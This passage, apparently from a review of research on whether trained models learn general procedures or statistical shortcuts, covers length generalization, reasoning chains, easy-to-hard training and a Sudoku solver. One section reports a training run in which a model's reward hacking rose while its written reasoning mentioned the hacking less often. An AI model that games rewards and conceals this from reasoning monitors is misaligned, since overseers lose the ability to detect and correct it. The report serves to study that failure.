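| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-priority, modified | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

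Accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%, where random guessing would score 50%, when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the label-priority generator so that true conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs. Before that change, training on both generators had seemed to solve the problem.

None of these test problems was deeper than the training problems. The model trained on label-priority data failed even on depth-2 problems from the other generator, which forward chaining solves in only two rounds. Forward chaining gives the same answer to a problem whichever generator produced it, so BERT was doing something else. Both generators can produce every problem in the family, but half a million examples are a tiny fraction of the possible problems, and the two generators tend to produce different ones.

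### Why the shortcuts cannot all be removed

The number of rules was one cue BERT learned to use. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rule-priority data, the answer was "true" in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. A model could therefore do better than guessing by using the number of rules alone.

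To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues discarded examples until both answers were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the model trained on the original data scored 95.5% on the original test and 88.3% on the balanced one. They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop. That is slightly too strong. A model trained on balanced data also dropped, from 97.0% to 94.4%, so the balanced problems seem a little harder in themselves, but that accounts for only about a third of the first model's drop. Balanced training also raised accuracy on label-priority problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, but the rest of the gap must have other causes.

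Balancing more features at once quickly requires generating many more problems. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", where p is more than half. Keeping all the "false" problems and an equal number of "true" ones leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of the total, so the generator has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems to end up with the same number. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, and balancing requires generating about 5.5 times as many. If the average rule length is also between 2.65 and 2.75 (counting facts as rules of length one), 97.5% are true and the factor is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and the factor is about 56. These figures cover just one combination of values. Balancing every feature is impossible, because a complete list of features describes the entire problem and so determines the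 answer.

Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that no one can remove every statistical clue from reasoning problems, but a trained model need not rely on those clues. Relying on a clue that is right 99% of the time still produces errors that the correct procedure avoids, so training somewhat favors the correct procedure if the model can learn it. In their experiments, BERT did not learn it when answering in a single pass without writing any steps.

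A second logic study tested models on longer problems that were hardly any harder. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) trained models to decide whether a set of sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" contains a contradiction. They used five fragments of English with different grammatical constructions. Models trained on sets of 15 to 30 sentences did nearly as well on longer sets in most fragments, but this doesn't show that they could handle harder problems. Proving a contradiction took an average of 3.50 sentences in the short sets and 3.58 in the long ones.

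However, accuracy depended on proof length. Averaged over the fragments, models trained on mostly easy problems spotted 93% of contradictions with proofs of up to 12 lines, but only 68% of those with proofs of 42 lines or more. Models trained on long proofs did worse on the easy problems. In one fragment they spotted 99% of the hard contradictions but only 33% of the easy ones, which no one who understood the logic would do. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that good scores on such tests have "only negative predictive power", meaning that the tests can show that a model lacks an ability, but not that it has one.

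### Counting instead of stepping

Researchers have studied length more than any other kind of difficulty. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's LaMDA language models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The step-by-step method is to read the string from left to right and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1. Models trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits were nearly perfect in that range, but their performance fell rapidly on longer strings, and a model with 64 billion parameters did no better than one with 244 million. The same happened when the models had to trace the values of variables through a short program.

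Anil and colleagues ruled out the possibility that such a model fails because it has never seen a symbol in position 30 and so can't process one there. They fixed the length at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones scored 100% in that range and no better than chance outside it, in tests that ranged from a single 1 to 30. This is what one would expect of a model that counts the 1s and has learned separately for each count whether to answer "odd" or "even", since learning the answer for 20 wouldn't help it with 21 or 3.

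Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, explain why transformers tend towards such solutions. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the symbols in its input, so it can't use one layer for each step of a long procedure. But it can combine steps in parallel. In parity, each symbol is an instruction, either "switch" or "leave alone". Neighboring instructions combine in pairs (two switches make a "leave alone"), then the results combine in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 symbols need only ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that every finite automaton has a solution of this kind, in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For many automata, including parity, a constant number of layers is enough.

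They call these solutions shortcuts, though each one gives the right answer on every input of the length it was built for, so no test at that length could reveal an error. A shortcut can still fail on longer inputs, since ten rounds of pairing, for example, are too few for 1,025 symbols. In their experiments, ordinary training found shortcuts for a wide variety of automata, and the trained models did poorly at unseen lengths. Networks that process one symbol at a time had less trouble with unseen lengths.

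In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles and a standard optimization problem. They represented each problem as a graph of intermediate results, which let them measure how much computation an answer needs. GPT-3, fine-tuned on multiplications up to a certain size, was almost perfect on new ones of that size and failed almost completely on larger ones. Part of a product is easy to get right without doing the whole multiplication. For example, the last digit of 3,847 × 2,916 depends only on 7 × 6. They also found that correct answers were more common when pieces of the same computation had appeared in the training data. They concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen before, without learning how to combine them in general.

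*Faith and Fate* also argues that errors accumulate over many steps. But this argument concerns how reliably the model performs each step, not whether its procedure is wrong, and it assumes that the model never corrects a mistake.

### Which tasks carry over

By 2023, the failures had led many researchers to suspect that transformers can't learn general procedures at all. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024), in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, showed that the outcome depends on the task. They trained small transformers from scratch and found three tasks on which success carried over to longer inputs:

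- Counting from one number to another. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect at 150.
- Finding the most frequent symbol in a string. Models trained on strings of at most 10 symbols still had a median accuracy of 50% at 60 symbols, with 52 possible symbols to choose from.
- Copying a string in which no symbol repeats. Models trained on up to 40 symbols were perfect at 50.

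The models did not have the same success on addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols. All 20 runs on addition and parity scored about 0% at longer lengths. An output counted as correct only if every symbol in it was correct.

The two copying tasks differ in whether symbols can repeat. If no symbol repeats, a model can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and write the one that follows, which works at any length. In a string such as "a a b a", the last symbol written may appear in several places, so the model has to keep track of exact positions, which is difficult for transformers.

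Zhou, Bradley and colleagues turned this into a prediction with RASP-L, a small programming language related to C-RASP, in which simple programs correspond to simple transformers. They conjecture that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. The transformer should therefore succeed on longer inputs if a short program solves the task at every length and the data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only in the training range. When all the training sequences in the counting task had the same length, the models didn't generalize to other lengths at all. The researchers admit that nobody can generally work out the shortest program that fits a data set, so nobody can say in advance how much variety is enough.

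Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found a trained counterpart of the truncated carry in their work on addition. They marked matching digits with letters so that a model could find them easily. With these marks, models that wrote the answer from left to right succeeded on random sums longer than those in training. But on sums with the longest possible carry chain, such as 381 + 619, the same setup failed completely beyond the training lengths, a fault that testing on random sums had not revealed. Models that wrote the answer from right to left passed both tests.

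Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested such predictions much more broadly. They checked seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of training on inputs of size 8 to 32 and testing on inputs up to 256. For each task they tried 27 configurations with five random seeds each, and counted the task as solved if at least one of the 135 runs succeeded. C-RASP did best, correctly predicting 13 of 16 outcomes on longer inputs. Across the theories, predictions of failure were much more accurate than predictions of success. Theorists usually show that a task is easy by building a transformer that solves it, but training isn't guaranteed to find that transformer.

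Only one configuration succeeded at following nested brackets of unlimited depth, and only with one of its five seeds, even though a very short C-RASP program solves the task. Five of the 27 configurations learned to look up what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol, and carried this over to size 256. This goes against the prediction from C-RASP, which can count but not look things up, that transformers can't do this reliably. On parity, models could not even fit the training data, with training accuracies of 50% to 59% at the smallest size, so the problem was in training rather than in extending a learned solution to larger sizes.

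Architecture also affects whether a model can handle longer inputs than it was trained on. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, on fifteen standard tasks. For each type, 19 runs succeeded at the training lengths. Twelve of those LSTM runs also succeeded on longer inputs, but none of the transformer runs did. One transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but did no better than chance by 50 symbols. Random slips can't explain so steep a drop, because a slip rate that left 90% of 40-symbol strings intact would still leave about 88% of 50-symbol strings intact.

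Transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly can do much better. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trained tiny models of this type on arithmetic, logic and list expressions nested one or two levels deep. The models then solved all 100 test problems per task at every depth from 3 to 30. By the rule of three, 2,800 correct answers put the average error rate for each task below about 0.1% on that mix of depths. This is strong evidence that training on easy problems can produce a procedure that works on much harder ones.

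Repeating layers doesn't guarantee success on harder problems. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) tested two models with repeated layers on several families of tasks, and success varied with both the model and the task. One family involves repeatedly applying a polynomial and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. On these tasks, one model succeeded for every composite divisor tested but for only one prime, 11.

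### Same score, different procedures

Copies of a model that differ only in their random starting weights can behave very differently on longer inputs, as the image classifiers described earlier did on altered images. Researchers noticed this before transformers became standard. *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (2018) trained 50 copies of a network with different seeds. All of them scored above 99% on the standard test, but their scores on longer inputs had a standard deviation of 20.6 percentage points, with some above 95%. No seed did well on every test, and seeds that did well on longer inputs tended to do badly on inputs with repeated symbols (the correlation was −0.71).

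Results on addition vary in the same way. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers on sums of up to 40 digits, using a favorable format and position encoding. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. All ten were perfect within the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. It also depended on the order of the training data and on when training stopped. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) likewise found that accuracy on longer sums rose and fell during training while accuracy on the trained lengths stayed steady.

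Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that, excluding two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit. Errors were about as common with a carry as without. This looks more like an unreliable version of the right method than a missing carry rule, so a bad run may not have learned a different procedure from a good one.

Sorting provides a clearer case of two distinct procedures. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, and every model reached perfect accuracy. When the researchers switched off the attention in the second layer, some models still sorted perfectly and others failed on nearly every list. The models that failed had relied on both layers, and with both intact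 they sorted much longer lists almost without error, while the models that used only one layer did not. With numbers from 1 to 128 and equal starting weights in both layers, 26 of 100 seeds produced the version that generalizes to longer lists.

The one-layer procedure fails on longer lists because their numbers are closer together, and it can't reliably tell close numbers apart. Sixteen numbers between 1 and 128 are about eight apart on average, while 64 are about two apart and all 128 are exactly one apart. The procedure therefore also fails on lists of 16 consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55 in scrambled order, even though the training lists are the same length.

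A random test would almost never reveal this. There are about 9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 16 numbers from 128, and only 113 of them give consecutive numbers. Training used about 250 million lists, so the chance that even one was consecutive is less than one in a billion. As with the truncated carry, a tester has to choose such cases on purpose.

A procedure that uses more of a model's layers does not always generalize better than a simpler one. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of model to find the smallest number in a list, the models that relied on one layer generalized better than those that used two. The two-layer models had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists, although they handled some lists with repeated numbers better. Each procedure has trouble with different inputs, and how well it generalizes depends on how common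 those inputs become as problems grow.

### Models that write out their steps

In most of these experiments the model had to answer immediately. Current language models usually write a chain of thought first, and writing out the steps might lead a model to learn the steps themselves. Anil and colleagues had already fine-tuned models to write out intermediate results, but the models still failed on longer problems. When a string was longer than those in training, even the early steps were often wrong.

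Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, made the broadest claim of this kind. They trained a small GPT-2, with four layers and a width of 32, to apply two operations to four-letter strings. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the last letter to the front. Applied in that order, they change ABCD to NOPQ and then to QNOP. The model wrote out the intermediate string before the answer. Zhao and colleagues then varied three things.

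In the *task* experiments, models trained on three of the four possible two-step sequences were tested on the fourth. The proportion of fully correct solutions fell from 100% to 0.01%. In two of these tests, the intermediate string was always right but the final answer was almost always wrong, apparently because the model followed a familiar first step with a familiar second one. When models trained on one order of the two operations were tested on the other, every final answer was right but every intermediate string was wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the model could use the order it knew and still get the right answer.

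To test *length*, they trained on four-letter strings and tested on strings of two, three, five and six letters. None of the solutions were correct, and the model tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained on two-step problems also failed on problems with one or three steps. To test *format*, they inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question. Changes to the letters or the names of the operations hurt performance most, while changes to other words had little effect. The format result is weak evidence of poor reasoning, since replacing a letter in the question can remove information that any solver would need.

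Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage". Their results show that a model can write correct-looking steps without carrying out the procedure the steps describe. But the training data did little to favor learning anything more general. When every training string has four letters, a rule that works only for four letters fits the data as well as a rule for any length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had already found that training on a single length prevents generalization even on an easy task. Similarly, when the training data contains only three two-step sequences, memorizing all three works as well as learning the two operations they combine. The model also learned previously unseen sequences quickly once about 0.015% of the examples came from them. Zhao and colleagues write that their findings extend to large pretrained models, but they didn't test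 any.

Studies from 2026 with more varied training give mixed results. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) found that models that answered directly performed nearly perfectly in distribution, but their performance collapsed outside it, especially on more deeply nested problems. Writing out the steps almost always improved generalization. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), models trained on complete step-by-step solutions to puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 were tested on sizes 8 to 10. Success depended mainly on the kind of puzzle and much less on model size. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer was rewarded only for correct final answers on a task of following a chain of links. Its training data included simple cases, and it learned to follow the chain one link at a time. It then solved every test problem,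 including ones more complex than any in training.

Some models learn a rule only partially, so neither "learned the rule" nor "memorized the data" describes them well. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained models on chains of operations on binary numbers while holding back one pair of operations. Accuracy on the chains seen in training was 88% to 94% whichever pair was missing. On the missing pair, it ranged from 28% to 73% in four cases that the paper examines closely. The lowest figure was for a pair that starts by discarding the last digit of the number, so different inputs give the same result and the training data contain less information about the rule. Even so, 28% was far better than the 7% achieved by a statistical method that only interpolates between known examples.

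### From small models to large ones

If a model fails outside its training range, and the experimenter has ruled out random slips and positions the model wasn't trained on, then the model did not learn the intended procedure. The best of these experiments rule these out by holding the length fixed, by choosing instances on which a suspected shortcut fails, or by finding that accuracy falls too steeply for random slips to explain. They show that a model can score almost perfectly while using a wrong procedure, and that ordinary training easily produces such models.

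Small models trained from scratch may not show how often this failure happens in large pretrained models. A large model has seen problems of many lengths and kinds, so a test that is out-of-distribution for a small model may be familiar to it. It may also write thousands of words before answering. To check whether small models are a good guide, Altabaa and colleagues gave their tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. The results matched poorly. At larger sizes, the language models failed to identify which of two symbols was in the majority, a task that small transformers had learned and extended to eight times the training length. However, they could check whether a graph contained a particular link, which the small transformers had failed to learn. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, 128. The exceptions included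 binary addition and nested brackets, and Altabaa and colleagues attributed the bracket failures to the unusual answer format.

Anil and colleagues saw an early sign of this difference in 2022. The same LaMDA models that failed on longer problems after fine-tuning did much better when they received a few worked examples in the prompt and wrote out their steps. In this setting, larger models did better than smaller ones.

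## Training methods that close the gap or hide it

Two separately trained copies of a model can get the same test score and behave very differently on longer problems, so a change in training might produce the right procedure more often. Researchers have tried giving models more steps before they answer, changing the form of the steps, and choosing the training problems differently. The in-distribution score is a poor guide to whether these changes work, because it is often already close to its maximum.

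### More steps before the answer

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that receive feedback only on their final answers, varying how many steps a model could take during training. Accuracy on problems unlike the training problems kept rising long after accuracy on familiar kinds of problems had levelled off.

Part of the explanation uses a ring of points, where the right answer for each point is the next one around the ring. The training examples cover every point except one. With three points, the learner is trained that 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 2, then tested on 2, where the right answer is 0. A learner that can represent any function can fit both examples perfectly and still output 0, 1 or 2 on the test.

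Now suppose the answer has to come from applying one function k times. The function can still be anything, but some overall results can't be produced this way.

| Applications (k) | Answers for point 2 that fit both training examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 or 1 |
| 6 | none, because no function fits both examples |

When k = 4, only the right answer is possible. Moving one point on, four times, goes once round the ring and ends one point on, so the right rule works. The answer 1 would mean that four applications swap points 1 and 2, but a function that swaps them once swaps them back the next time, so after four applications each is where it started. The answer 2 would mean that points 1 and 2 both end up at 2. On three points, any function brings every point into a loop within two applications. Points 1 and 2 are both results of four applications,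 so they are in loops, and they cannot both end up at 2 because points in loops never merge.

Xue and colleagues prove that larger rings work similarly. With 2,311 points, about 79% of all values of k from 2,310 upward leave only the right rule. But more repetition is not always better. With three points, k = 3 permits only a wrong answer. The example shows that requiring repeated steps can favor the right rule even when the learner starts with no preference, but it does not show that real training works this way.

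In the paper's second example, more steps always help. A simplified transformer sees an unlimited number of data points and has to find the coefficients of the linear equation they follow. Training inputs have one of two variances, and the model can fit both perfectly with any even number of steps, k. If the training variances are 1 and 3 and the test variance is 2, the squared test error per coefficient is 1/(2ᵏ − 1)². That is 0.11 for two steps, 0.0044 for four and 0.000015 for eight. As k grows, the model comes closer to gradient descent, a general method that improves an estimate through repeated corrections and works over a range of variances.

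Extra steps can also help when a shortcut remains available. Training usually discourages some solutions more than others, for example by penalizing large weights. If this penalty is larger for the shortcut than for the proper procedure, the model relies less on the shortcut once it has enough steps to carry out the procedure. In an artificial example, Xue and colleagues prove that the error outside the training distribution falls from at least 0.81 with one step to at most 0.056 with eight, while the in-distribution error never exceeds 0.006. They acknowledge that a shortcut the penalty does not discourage could persist regardless of the number of steps.

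They then tested the idea on transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. Each problem was a string of 12 symbols. The model had to start at the last symbol and make four hops, each to the symbol just after the current symbol's previous occurrence. In "b d a b c a", for example, the first hop goes from the final a to the second b, and the next goes to d. Training used only strings in which the positions visited added up to an even number, and the out-of-distribution test used strings with an odd total. In-distribution accuracy was close to 100% with about two loops, so anyone choosing the number of loops by the usual validation score would have stopped there, even though accuracy on the odd strings kept improving up to about 44 loops.

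The other experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Xue and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 900 problems about the roots of polynomials. Each copy had a different cap on the length of its solutions, from 128 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on new polynomial problems peaked at a cap of 256 and then fell slightly. Accuracy on a different task, evaluating arithmetic expressions, kept rising as the cap increased to 4,096. The pattern was the same when every model could write up to 4,096 tokens in the test, so the cap during training caused it.

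With the lowest caps, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose just as the solutions suddenly became shorter. The models had learned to answer with little working. One problem asked for |n| · |m|, where n/m is the smallest root of 5x³ + 13x² + 4x − 4 = 0. The roots are −2, −1 and 2/5, so the answer is 2. The model trained with a 128-token cap wrote only "2". The model trained with a 256-token cap wrongly listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, then reached the right answer by mistaking −2 for the smallest of them. The model trained with a 4,096-token cap tested possible roots one at a time, although it wrongly rejected −1.

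Neither experiment tested harder instances. The odd strings need as many hops as the even ones, and the arithmetic expressions are a different kind of problem. The results are good evidence that a learned procedure can keep changing while its in-distribution score stays flat, but weaker evidence that longer solutions in the training data help a model solve harder problems of the same kind. The language-model experiment also used only 100 test problems for each task.

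### Steps that look the same at any length

When a model writes out its steps, their format can determine whether it solves problems that need more steps. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues trained small transformers to decide whether two points in a network were connected. On random networks, a model got more than 80% right, apparently helped by a shortcut based on how many links each point had. The team therefore switched to rings, where every point has the same number of links.

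All the networks had 24 points and 24 links. In training, the model had to trace a path of six links from the first point, writing down each point it reached. It soon did this perfectly. In the test, the path had twelve links. The input was no longer than before, but the model failed because it had learned to write out a path of a particular length.

Abbe and colleagues fixed this with an inductive scratchpad. At each step the model can use only the question and the latest state, which here is the current point, and the method renumbers the positions so that every step looks like the first. The model then handled the twelve-link paths. With inductive scratchpads, models trained on parity problems of up to 30 bits succeeded at 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random seed. For addition, one format extended success from 10 digits to 18. Another, which writes the sums less naturally, extended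 it from 4 digits to 26.

*Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths* (Xiao and Liu, 2025) explains why format matters so much. Short examples alone don't determine the rule for longer inputs, so the paper proposes a condition under which they do. A fixed number of short pieces of the input must always determine the next symbol. Ordinary addition violates this condition. In 123 + 567, after the last column, the next digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. The pieces "123" and "567" also occur in 12,342 + 45,678, but there the next digit at the same step is 2. A model that relies on these pieces can't tell which digits to add. Adding marks to the format that point to the current digits removes the conflict.

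Xiao and Liu proved that, for problems that meet the condition, a transformer exists that works at every length. They also trained models that succeeded on addition, multiplication and division at every length they tested. In both studies, however, people supplied the procedure and a notation designed for it. The results show that transformers can learn a step that works at any length, but not that a model will find such a step when nobody has written it down.

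### Practising on easy problems

For many tasks nobody can supply the steps, or even the answers to the hardest problems. A developer may then have to train on easy problems, whose answers people can check, and hope that the ability extends to the others. This is easy-to-hard generalization, and it matters most where people want to use a model precisely because they cannot solve the problem themselves. (Some hard problems are exceptions. Finding the root of an equation may take a lot of work, but anyone can check it by substitution.)

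Training has produced better results than the failures of small models might suggest. In 2024, Hase and colleagues and, separately, Sun and colleagues found that training on easy reasoning problems can help language models with harder ones. Several studies from 2026 support this finding, mostly using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training favors those that score above the group's average.

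In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested *curriculum learning*, the practice of showing a model easy problems first. They used synthetic word problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly. In one family of problems, each step combines the previous result with a new fact. They trained models on problems of one to five steps and tested them on problems of up to 18. The table gives the accuracy of two small Llama models from Meta, in percent.

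| Model | Training with GRPO | 5 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps | 11 to 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 39 | 18 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random order | 90 | 71 | 60 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Easy first | 91 | 73 | 63 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 75 | 59 | 62 | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random order | 98 | 95 | 94 | 87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Easy first | 97 | 96 | 94 | 87 |

The order made almost no difference, whichever schedule, kind of problem or model Mordig and colleagues tried. But training on easy problems helped a lot on problems two or three times as long as any in training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions helped less than GRPO, and on two of the three kinds of problem it could leave a model worse at hard instances than before training.

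Accuracy still fell as problems got longer, and Mordig and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to learn the underlying rules. The larger model's scores fit a milder explanation, that it makes independent errors at a constant rate per step. At the rate implied by its 98% accuracy on five-step problems, it would score about 96% at ten steps and 94% on the longest group, not far above its actual 94% and 87%. The smaller model would score 81% and about 74% on the same assumption, but it scored only 60% and 27%. Its steps must become less reliable as problems get longer, or its procedure must fail in some other way.

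Planning problems gave a similar result. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) asked models for the shortest time in which someone could finish a task when some steps can happen at once. For example, mowing a lawn requires getting the mower out (5 minutes), filling it with gas (5), checking the parts (15), starting it (5) and mowing (60). Filling and checking can overlap, so the answer is 85 minutes. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler problems, those with at most 14 steps and links between steps combined. GRPO gave the best results on more complex problems, and every other method helped except fine-tuning on answers without reasoning.

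The same models that succeeded on harder instances mostly failed to carry the procedure over to a different form of the problem. After training on plans written as graphs or computer code, they did little better, and sometimes worse, on the equivalent plans in ordinary English. One model trained on graphs added up all the times, which works only when no steps overlap and would give 90 minutes for the lawn.

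The order of training did matter when problems came as both graphs and English. A model trained first on graphs and then on English solved 78.2% of the English problems, compared with 69.8% for a model given the same amount of training on English alone and 43.1% for one trained in the reverse order. A curriculum can evidently help when its first stage teaches something that is harder to learn in the second, even though sorting by difficulty did not help in the study by Mordig and colleagues.

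### How much easy problems can teach

Easy problems may even be better training for hard ones than hard problems are. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained small Qwen models with GRPO on MATH, a public collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on the hardest levels when it trained only on levels 1 to 3 than when it trained on the full set, scoring 29.0% rather than 24.9% on level 4 and 14.9% rather than 12.5% on level 5. The smaller amount of training data doesn't explain the improvement, because training on a random sample of the same size, drawn from all levels, gave worse results than training on the full set.

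This is likely because GRPO learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. If every attempt fails, it has no better solution to favor, so hard problems add little except noise. The comparison is therefore limited evidence for easy training, which did better partly because hard training achieved so little. A model that solves 14.9% of level 5 problems has not mastered them. The advantage also shrank as model size increased. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of training gave overall scores of 46.9% and 47.0%, and Yadav and colleagues expect larger models to benefit from harder problems.

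If a program can generate problems and check the answers, developers can raise the difficulty as the model improves and rely less on carry-over from easier problems. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, prioritise generator settings that produce problems the model solves sometimes but not reliably. They score each problem by the share of attempts that failed, or zero if every attempt failed, so two successes in eight attempts score 0.75. The method then makes small changes to the high-scoring settings to find new ones. On the Dice task, it reached 71.8, while methods with less adaptive training levelled off at 33.3.

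This method extends the training range to harder problems, but problems beyond the new limit remain untested. It also needs an automatic way to check answers at every difficulty, which is missing where people can verify only easy answers.

Developers can also give less weight to training problems that reward a shortcut, but only if they can recognize those problems. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 70% of the training examples followed a shortcut, such as judging whether two numbers add up to at least ten by looking only at the first. Ordinary training gave a robustness score of 19.4%, and filtering the data raised it to 54.6%. The paper's own method compares each example's effect on the model with the effect of validation examples that all follow the true rule, so developers must already have problems on which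 the shortcut fails.

The same difficulty affects the evidence for easy-to-hard generalization as a whole. Researchers can measure it only on hard problems with known answers, which they use as stand-ins for problems nobody can check. The studies above give good reason to expect models to generalize to problems a few times longer or a level or two harder, especially after reinforcement learning. They give much less reason to expect this on far longer or harder problems, or on problems that differ in form as well as difficulty.

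### Training that hid the shortcuts

Training can also hide a shortcut without removing it. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a plan to take a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the checks without solving the problem. Developers call this *reward hacking* when it earns the model a reward they meant for something else. Reading the reasoning is one way to catch it, unless training has taught the model to leave such plans out.

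Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes such a case. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

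The 61% figure is based on word counts, so the number of openly discussed reward hacks may have fallen much less. If the 26% rise applies to reward hacks in general, then for every 100 at the start (about 89 open and 11 silent), there would be 126 at the end (about 80 open and 46 silent). Open hacks would have fallen by about a tenth, and silent ones would have roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without pressure on the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the pressure caused the drop, but one pair of runs cannot show how large the effect usually is.

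Anyone judging this run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that reward hacking was becoming rarer, when it was probably becoming more common. Testing the model on problems where the shortcut gives a wrong answer would still reveal the hacking, whatever the model wrote.

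## Evidence from inside the models

If testers could read a model's learned procedure directly, they would not need a hard problem to reveal it. Researchers have looked for the procedure in models' internal activity and in the steps models write out before answering. Internal activity has given better evidence so far, but mostly in small models. Even a correct description of a procedure may not show where it stops working.

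### A Sudoku solver that fails on easy puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), published in 2025, is a small network for grid puzzles, with 27 million parameters. It works by updating a *hidden state*, a large set of numbers that starts out the same for every puzzle, rather than by writing text. At each step, the same layers take in the puzzle and the current state and produce a new state. After up to 16 steps, an output layer turns the state into a complete grid. After training on 1,000 extremely hard Sudokus and altered copies of them, HRM solved 55.0% of new ones at the same level, while three language models from early 2025 solved none.

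To save computing time, the developers adjusted the model one step at a time, without tracing errors back through all the earlier steps. They justified this by assuming that once the state gives the right answer, it is a *fixed point*, meaning that further steps don't change it.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested this assumption. It held on the very hard Sudokus, where the model kept every solution it reached. Ren and Liu then blanked out a single row or cell in complete grids. On these puzzles, the model often found the answer within a few steps and then changed it to a wrong one. It stayed stable only about 75% of the time. On some puzzles with one empty cell, it never gave the right answer at all. The model can fail on such puzzles because it writes all 81 cells afresh, so it can overwrite digits that were already there.

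Ren and Liu blame the training data. Each step was trained to turn an extremely hard puzzle into its solution, and nearly complete grids arose only inside the model, after earlier steps had filled in most of the blanks. They therefore added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in. This eliminated the failures on simple puzzles but raised accuracy on the hard ones only from 55.0% to 59.9%. Someone watching the usual test score would have had little reason to suspect the problem or notice that it had been fixed.

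Models fail, then, because problems are too different from their training problems, even if the new problems are easier. A Sudoku with one empty cell is the easiest kind, but the training set contained nothing like it. The parity models described earlier likewise failed on strings with fewer 1s than in training. A tester who only makes problems harder will miss such failures.

### False resting points

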